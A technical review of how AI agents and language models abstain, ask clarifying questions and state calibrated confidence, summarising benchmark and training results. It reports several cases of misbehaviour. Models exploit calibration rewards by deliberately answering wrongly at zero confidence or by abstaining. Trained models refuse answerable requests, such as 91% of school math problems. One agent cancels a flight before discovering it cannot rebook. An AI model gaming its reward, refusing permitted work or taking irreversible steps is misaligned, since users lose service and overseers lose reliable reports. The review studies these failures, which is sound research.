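The right response depends on why the agent is uncertain. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. If a fact is missing, such as a shop's refund policy, the agent should look it up, since the customer may not know it either. If two tools return conflicting results, it can repeat the query or check another source. If doubt remains before an action that it can't undo, it should hand the task over or stop. The agent can't tell these cases apart from a single confidence score, so it or the software around it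 also has to identify the cause of the uncertainty.

A good clarifying question has possible answers that would lead to different actions. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if that reduction is worth the interruption. For example, asking what a customer means by "the second one" could settle a refund, but asking for their postcode wouldn't help, even if the agent is just as unsure of it.

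Agents often fail to notice that they need to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could get each piece back by asking a specific question. The table shows the share of tasks that models solved at least once in three attempts.

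| Model and task | With all the information | When it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
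| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

The tasks were designed to be unsolvable without every missing piece of information, so one unasked question could cause a failure. Many gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions without exploring. These models are several releases old, and newer ones may ask more often.

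Asking late can be worse than not asking. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, agents did worse with any kind of clarification than if they had never asked. A refund agent should therefore settle what the customer wants before it starts, but may have to ask about a missing order number when a lookup fails.

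Training can improve these decisions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. HiL-Bench is harder because the agent encounters the gaps while it works.

When an agent is unsure about its next action, it can hand just that action to a stronger model, as in *ReDAct* (2026). Across 2,411 steps in ALFWorld, uncertainty about the chosen action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty in the reasoning before it. This is another reason to score uncertainty about the order number and amount in a payment command.

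### Conformal abstention

A threshold based on the consequences of each action depends on accurate probabilities. Conformal methods instead choose a threshold that limits how often the system releases a wrong answer, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) presents one such method.

1. Collect n held-out labelled cases and choose α, the highest acceptable chance that a new case ends in a released wrong answer.

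2. Calculate j = (n + 1) × α, rounded down. With 300 cases and an α of 6.5%, j is 19.

3. Sort the wrong answers by confidence, highest first. Set the cutoff just above the 19th, so that at most 18 of them would pass.

4. Release a new answer only if its confidence is above the cutoff.

This works because the new case can produce a released error only if it is among the 19 most confident wrong answers in the 301 cases made up of it and the other 300. If it is equally likely to be any of the 301, the chance of that is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. This limit applies to the average over possible calibration samples and new cases, so a team with an unlucky sample could have a higher rate of released errors.

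The limit applies to all cases, including those where the system abstains. With a 5% limit and 1,000 cases, the system may release 50 wrong answers. If its coverage is 30%, it releases 300 answers, so about 17% of them could be wrong. A customer who receives an answer probably cares more about the 17% than the 5%.

Limiting the error rate among released answers is harder. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that standard conformal risk control needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers released, but it can raise or lower the error rate among released answers, depending on whether the next answer released is right.

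A team can instead use the observed error rate to calculate a statistical upper limit on the true rate. For a threshold chosen in advance, CASEL uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate. Here n is now the number of released cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The refund agent made 18 mistakes in 600 actions, or 3%, which gives an upper limit of 8% when δ is 5%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 4.4%, so the choice of method matters a lot when errors are rare. A team that compares many thresholds on the same data needs a more conservative limit.

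Some error targets require a lot of abstention however good the score is. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), if a system gets a share μ of all cases wrong and the target error rate among released answers is at most α, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. For the refund agent, reducing the error rate from 10% to 4% means abstaining on at least 6.25% of requests, even if every mistake scores lower than every correct answer. With the three confidence levels it actually has, the agent would have to hand over 40%.

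An overall error limit can also hide a high error rate in one group, such as refunds for damaged goods. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), errors under a standard threshold exceeded the limit for individual groups in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of cases.

All these conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally likely in any order. Steps within a run violate this assumption because each step depends on the earlier ones, and stopping some runs changes which later steps the system sees. Lin and colleagues note that even if each step has a valid 1% limit, the general limit for a run of T steps is T × 1%. For 50 steps that is 50%, which is hardly useful.

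A team can avoid part of this problem by treating each complete run as one case, with one score and one outcome. Steps within a run can then depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. A change of customers or policy can still break the guarantee. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the exchangeability assumption and keeps adjusting its abstention rule as feedback arrives. This suits systems that get quick feedback on whether they were right, but a shop may never find out about a refund it shouldn't have paid.

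### Announcing the penalty in the prompt

It takes less work to tell the model how answers are scored and let it decide whether to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses a prompt that gives the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and tells the model to score as high as possible. With 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, the model should answer only above 89% confidence. With 8 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the threshold is 11%, so even a random guess among the four options is worthwhile.

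*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined such payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under its main prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. The table gives results on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Each cell shows the share of questions answered, then the share of those answers that were wrong.

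| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% wrong | 29%, 22% wrong | 56%, 36% wrong |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% wrong | 70%, 33% wrong | 71%, 32% wrong |
| Llama-3-8B | 96%, 68% wrong | 0.2%, 12% wrong | 45%, 52% wrong |

The prompt reduced errors without making Llama abstain on nearly everything. For GPT-5 mini, however, ranking answers by stated confidence and releasing the same number from the top of the ranking gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%.

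The models don't seem to work out a threshold from the payoffs. I-CALM's payoffs imply answering only above 70% confidence, so a well-calibrated model that followed this threshold would get at most 30% of its answers wrong. Without the five principles, GPT-5 mini got 42% wrong. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which implies a threshold above 99%, barely changed the error rate. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced the error rate to 29%. At that reward, a model that maximized its expected score would never answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

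Terven and colleagues compared stating a threshold in the prompt with having software apply it afterwards. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85% on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of questions when the prompt stated the threshold, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Its average score was −0.14, worse than the zero it would have got for never answering. When software filtered the answers by the recalibrated score, 20% of questions got an answer, 23% of those answers were wrong, and the average score was +0.02. A penalty prompt is easy enough to try, but for payments the shop should have ordinary software compare the recalibrated score with the threshold.

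## Training a model to abstain

Telling a model about the penalty for errors often doesn't make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose points for each wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question. Never answering would score zero. The alternative is to train the model, either on examples that express doubt or by rewarding it for abstaining.

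### Learning from examples of doubt

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with correct answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) argues that this can teach a model to guess. If the examples include facts the model never learned, they train it to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

In R-Tuning, researchers first have the model answer every training question and check its answers. They then add a question after each training question's correct answer, asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They fine-tune the model on all these examples. When the trained model answers a new question, software asks whether it is sure and combines the probability of "sure" with that of the answer into a confidence score.

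They tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and measured average precision, which is high when the most confident answers are mostly right. The largest model's average precision on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 69%, compared with 52% after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects absent from the training data, it was 77%, compared with 67%. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the gains were under half a percentage point on familiar subjects, and the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar ones (75% against 78%).

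A variant sorts the questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are marked "I am unsure". This usually worked even better, but it would presumably teach the model to be sure of any wrong answer it gives every time.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

Since then, developers have made models much better at reasoning, largely by rewarding them for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects abstention. It uses 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some of these have no known answer, others rest on a false premise, and many leave out essential information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but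 doesn't give the dog's weight.

As mentioned earlier, reasoning training reduced abstention, even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most. Letting one reasoning model, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy but made it abstain less on unsolvable word problems. Its reasoning often contained doubts that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. This suggests that the models can detect more unsolvable problems than their answers show.

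The researchers also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy from each stage of post-training. The first two stages, fine-tuning on examples and training on human preferences, mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing information. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, without causing many needless abstentions.

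Later studies found much the same in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap, but they kept reasoning. Training several small models with a reward that penalized this extra reasoning improved their abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%, without reducing their ability to answer. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 models abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

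Reasoning training doesn't inevitably have this effect, since gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model and abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions. The effect probably depends on whether training ever makes abstaining worthwhile.

### Three rewards instead of two

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model usually writes several responses to the same question. A grader scores each one, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Suppose there are two responses, a wrong answer and an abstention. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1, both score −1 and the model learns nothing from the pair. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. When the responses to a question include more right answers than wrong ones, abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely.

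In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models this way, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The table shows how the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did on new CRAG questions when it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 51% | 49% | 0% |
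| R-Tuning | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Two rewards | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Three rewards | 57% | 19% | 24% |

Adding the third reward halved the errors compared with using two rewards, but reduced accuracy by about four points. Training reduced Llama's errors from 53% to 21% and its accuracy from 32% to 31% when it answered without documents, averaged over CRAG and three sets of questions absent from training. For the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, errors fell from 61% to 13%, but accuracy fell more than Llama's, from 23% to 19%.

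Wei and colleagues also tried labelling in advance the questions that the model couldn't answer, meaning those it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Abstaining on these questions earned a full point. This made the results slightly worse, and Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the labels going out of date as the model learns. R-Tuning has the same weakness, because its labels describe the model before training.

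The rewards of 1, 0 and −1 correspond to a confidence threshold of only 50%, so the refund agent, whose threshold is 96%, would need a much larger penalty for errors.

### Training for different penalties

In a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues deducted λ points for each wrong answer and trained a separate model for each value of λ. They first used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

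With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got less than 2% wrong, and it abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles about 80 steps into training but only 10% by step 300, so stopping at step 80 would have made the method look like a failure.

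On the harder levels of the MATH competition problems, a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, got 11.4% wrong with no penalty. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25% and lowered the share of right answers by only about one point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and got only about 63% right. Compared with no penalty, it lost about three right answers for every error it avoided.

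Training a separate model for every penalty is expensive, so the researchers also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. The single model did slightly worse than a model trained only on the average penalty.

They suggest treating an abstention as a signal to ask again, using either the same model or one that abstains less often. Asking the same model again can produce more right answers, but it also produces more mistakes. On the logic puzzles, giving the model with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Abstentions nearly disappeared, and the share of wrong or malformed answers grew from about 3% to 7%. Software that automatically retries whenever an agent declines a refund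 could undo some of the agent's training in the same way.

### Why training can stall or collapse

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so a model that rarely abstains may never learn to. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, where they trained Granite-3.3-2B on competition mathematics, sampling eight responses per question. Before training, the model replied "I don't know" to 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt offered that option. At that rate, only about one question in 400 would have an abstention among its eight responses. After training, the model never abstained.

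A larger penalty for errors doesn't necessarily teach a model to abstain. Terven and colleagues used a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the confidence threshold. If every sampled response is an answer, raising τ lowers all their rewards by the same amount. Training compares each response's reward with the average of the others, so the change cancels out.

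One possible solution is to fine-tune the model on some examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues did this with Granite, using medical questions in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halved the errors of the original model, which had got 54% wrong. But reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning had produced a model that got 66% right and 34% wrong. The abstaining model was wrong on 43% of the problems it answered, so there is little sign that it abstained on the ones it was more likely to get wrong. The test set had only about 100 problems, so the difference between the 43% and 34% error rates could be due to chance.

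A model can also fail in the opposite way, by abstaining on almost everything. On multiple-choice medical questions, Granite abstained 7% of the time when abstaining scored −0.25 points, 78% when it scored 0, and 100% when it scored 0.3. With abstaining scored at 0.3, the larger Qwen-3-4B abstained on only 41% of questions. Its errors fell from 33% to 10%, but its accuracy also fell, from 68% to 48%.

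The models' accuracy before training probably explains much of this difference. Granite got 47% right and 53% wrong, so it averaged −0.06 points when it answered everything, less than the zero for always abstaining. Qwen averaged 0.35 when it answered everything, slightly more than the 0.3 for always abstaining. A team can make this comparison before it starts training. If always abstaining scores higher than answering everything, the model can improve its score by abstaining on every question, without learning which ones it gets wrong.

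Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found another cause of collapse. Ordinary training methods adjust a model less and less as it comes to favour one outcome. A model that abstains on 999 of 1,000 attempts rarely produces anything better to learn from, so it can get stuck there even if right answers earn a higher reward. In a simple maze with a safe square as the fallback, a model trained with one standard method learned to always choose that square when the fallback reward was 0.3 or more, and almost never chose it when the reward was 0.1.

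Their method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes. With c as the value of abstaining, between 0 and 1, the objective is:

(1 − c) × ln P(right) + c × ln(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm gives rare successes a much larger weight. Suppose that c is 0.4 and that in 16 attempts at a problem, the model answers correctly once, abstains 12 times and answers wrongly three times. With ordinary rewards, the correct answer counts 2.5 times as much as an abstention. In GracefulRL it counts about 20 times as much, before training subtracts the group average.

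The researchers trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, for five values of c, from 0 to 0.8, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each prompt included an instruction on how cautious to be, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. They then tested the model on AIME, a harder competition. It got 79.1% wrong at the least cautious setting and 8.9% wrong at the most cautious, where its share of right answers was only 3.1 points lower. One model can therefore cover a wide range of caution, although Reinforced Hesitation's single model barely responded to the penalty. The two studies differ in several ways besides the objective, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

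The model is still far from reliable at the cautious setting. It answered at most about 21% of the questions correctly at the boldest setting, and therefore at most about 18% at the cautious one. This means at least a third of the answers it gave at the cautious setting were wrong, although with abstaining valued at 0.8 it should have answered only when it was more than 80% confident.

Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a score that combines missed and needless abstentions rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. A standard Qwen model of the same size scored 0.59.

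### Training the model or a separate selector

Instead of training the answering model to abstain, a team could train a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on short factual questions, using Qwen3-14B.

The first approach used four versions of reinforcement learning, which differed in how many responses they compared at a time, whether the model practised each question at one threshold or three, and whether the reward changed with the threshold. Each version was trained three times on 504 questions, from different random starting points.

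For the second, the original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 questions. The researchers used these 8,000 labelled answers to train a copy of the model, with a small set of added weights, to predict from only the question and the answer whether the answer was right. They recalibrated the copy's scores on another 500 questions, and software released an answer only if its score was above the threshold.

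The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The confidence filter uses the original model's recalibrated P(True) score. The average score uses the reward with τ, so a model that always abstains scores zero.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA errors among answers | TriviaQA average score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open errors among answers | NQ-Open average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
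| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. It did better in all three training runs. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two answers. The selector answered 21% of questions there, and 11% of those answers were wrong. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16% and the filter's was 23%.

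The selector's gain came from learning something about the questions and answers that the original confidence score didn't capture. When the researchers used the same 8,000 labels only to readjust that score, the results barely changed. The selector also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78.

None of the changes to reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. For example, making the reward depend on the requested threshold helped in two of the three training runs and hurt in the third. This isn't strong evidence against training the answering model, because the reinforcement-learning runs used about a quarter as many questions as the selector did and started without any examples of abstention. The 12 reinforcement-learning runs also took almost 24 hours, compared with less than two hours for the three selectors.

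The selector did better than the filter on NQ-Open, a set of questions it hadn't trained on, but worse than always abstaining. At the 65% threshold, the automatic grader marked 46% of the released answers as wrong, above the 35% limit. After the researchers corrected a sample of the grader's labels, the average score was −0.004, with an interval that included zero. The selector may therefore have done about as well as always abstaining, but there is no evidence that it did better.

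For a deployer who can't retrain a commercial model, the selector is more practical because it works on text alone. A shop could label several thousand of its agent's past decisions and train a small open model to predict which were right, based on the request, the relevant records and the proposed refund. Terven and colleagues tested only a selector built from the same model that wrote the answers, so a selector for another company's model would need its own test. The shop should also check that using the selector costs it less than handing every request to a person.

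### Abstaining part-way through a run

An agent often can't tell at the start whether it should abstain, because a search may or may not find the missing fact. According to *BAPO* (2026), search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never admit that they don't know. A reward for abstaining can easily teach an agent to give up instead of searching, because giving up is much easier.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. With a reward of just 0.05 points for abstaining, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 52% of test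 questions, while one that had first learned from example runs abstained on 2%.

Their solution is to set the reward separately for each question. They first estimate p, the agent's chance of answering it correctly without abstention training, and then set:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

A smaller γ encourages the agent to keep trying. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.13 points on a question the agent gets right half the time, and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. The training also lowers the reward whenever the agent abstains more often than expected. When applied to an agent that had already learned from example runs, this training reduced the error rate among answers from 44% to 34%. Accuracy fell from 55% to 53%, and the agent abstained on 19% of questions. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining gave a similar error rate but reduced accuracy to 49%.

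An agent that can change things may abstain too late for it to help. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, means that it should decline or ask. For 37% of the pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

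Of the 17 models tested, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half. Some agents abstained only after doing damage. For instance, an agent, asked to cancel a flight and rebook, cancelled first, found no suitable alternative and then told the user it couldn't complete the request. If the reward depended only on the closing message, this would count as a proper abstention. To train a refund agent, the shop would have to check the payment record before rewarding the agent for declining.

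Arora and colleagues trained an agent to play Minesweeper, a puzzle game in which moves are irreversible. Revealing a mine counts as an error, and surviving without finishing the puzzle counts as a fallback. Without a reward for the fallback, the agent won 67% of games and hit a mine in 17%, mostly late in the game, when it had nothing to gain from playing safe. With a reward of 0.5 for the fallback, it won 77% and hit a mine in 6%. They haven't tested the method on coding agents or on long runs.

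A system can also stop a model while it is still reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of continuing as the model writes, and stop it when that value falls below the reward for abstaining. On mathematics problems, the answers the model did give were more accurate than those from existing methods.

### Refusing answerable requests

Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could have answered. When Wei and colleagues tested their version of R-Tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model abstained on 91% of them and got 2% right. Without this training, the model got 83% right. It was trained on factual questions, and seems to have learned to say "I don't know" without learning when it should. The version trained with three rewards got 85% right and abstained on 3%.

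How often a model abstains can also depend more on the model than on the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's abstentions with the correct option present were not necessarily all mistakes, since a model that can't identify the answer may be right to abstain. But a model that abstains often isn't necessarily good at detecting when no option is correct.

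Needless abstentions may also affect some people more than others. *To Answer or to Abstain* warns that models know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so people who ask about them may receive more refusals.

Whether training a model to abstain saves money depends on what happens to the requests it declines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop's refund agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong and each error costs $200, for a total of $20,000. After training, it hands over 80 of those 100 requests, along with 150 of the 900 it would have got right. If a person reviews all 230 for $8 each and makes no mistakes, the reviews cost $1,840 and the 20 remaining errors cost $4,000, for a total of $5,840. If nobody reviews them and each refusal costs the shop $100 in lost business, the total is $27,000, which is $7,000 more than before training.

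## Training a model to state an accurate confidence

Training a model to abstain builds a threshold into it. If the cost of a human review changes, so does the best threshold, and the team may have to retrain the model. The team can instead train the model to answer every question and give an accurate probability that each answer is right. A user or the surrounding software can then apply the threshold. Suppose the refund agent's mistakes still cost $200 but a review now costs $20 instead of $8 (all invented figures). The best threshold falls from 96% to 90%, and the shop only has to change one number in its software.

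### A reward for honesty and correctness

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores any confidence the model states, so a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points whether it states 30% or 100%. In practice, such training tends to raise confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to above 98%.

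Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q as the stated confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, then:

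expected reward = p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model's expected score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That score is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The squared penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. But it is a bad reward on its own, because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

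Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, can cause the same problem even when right answers earn an extra point, because its penalty has no upper limit. In a toy task, a model had to predict which of five options would be drawn next after seeing at most five draws. When trained with the logarithmic reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, whereas it got 34% right when trained with the RLCR reward. The logarithmic reward did not cause this problem on HotpotQA.

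### Results inside and outside the training domain

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with both, one or neither of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence in the answer. The table compares this version with a model trained only for correctness, which was tested with and without a separate classifier that predicts whether each answer is right.

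| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

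Most of the gain came from the reward. RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.09 even without the written analysis, while asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis barely helped, leaving its error at 0.34.

A second version used 15,000 mathematics problems for training. RLCR again had almost no effect on accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched the classifier after a short round of fine-tuning on examples of uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 51% to 44%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

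The average calibration error of 0.21 on new tasks combines large errors in both directions. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model got 12% right and had an error of 0.34, which must be mostly overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right and had an error of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence. Its confidence didn't change enough when questions became much harder or easier. The correctness-trained model had an error of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because its stated confidence was always near 100% and about nine in ten of its answers happened to be right. A team that tests calibration on only one new task can therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion.

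### Comparing reward functions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The model must score highest, on average, when it reports its true confidence, and a right answer must never score less than a wrong one at the same confidence. Doubling RLCR's penalty breaks the second condition. At 10% confidence, a right answer then scores −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02. A model with less than a 50% chance of being right scores higher on average if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

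Such rewards were tested on three small models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed, and c stands for the stated confidence.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.0% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0% | below 0.01 | none |
| 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 9.5% | 0.02 | 0.97 |
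| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 28.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 1 − (1 − c)² (RLCR) | −c² | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The model trained with the logarithmic reward in the third row got fewer than 10% of the questions right, although the reward looks excellent on confidence alone. The loss of accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. The doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems (67.1% against 67.4%), but on a harder set the model got almost nothing right.

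Some models exploited the reward by abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer. On questions with both relevant sources removed, Qwen3-4B abstained 6% of the time after training for correctness, 53% with the doubled penalty and 66% with the logarithmic reward. It abstained 25% of the time with RLCR's reward, even though that reward is never higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. This may be because RLCR gives very little reward for answers that are unlikely to be right. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the correctness reward.

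Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties used in abstention training. In a test with threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and abstaining scores 0. Stating a confidence c amounts to taking one such test for every t, answering those with a threshold below c and abstaining in the rest. The weighted sum of the scores is a safe reward, whatever the weights. RLCR's reward corresponds to a weight of 2(1 − t), so the test with a threshold of 96% gets less than a tenth of the weight of the test at 50%.

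This is a drawback for the refund agent. If a refund is 90% likely to be right, claiming 99% reduces the expected reward only from 0.81 to 0.80. But the refund would then pass the 96% threshold, so the agent would pay it when it should hand the case over. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The same exaggeration then reduces the expected reward by 0.14, about 17 times as much. This reward lowered accuracy by about two percentage points or less on three of the four question sets. On the harder mathematics problems, however, accuracy was 26%, compared with 41% for RLCR's reward and 42% for rewarding correctness alone.

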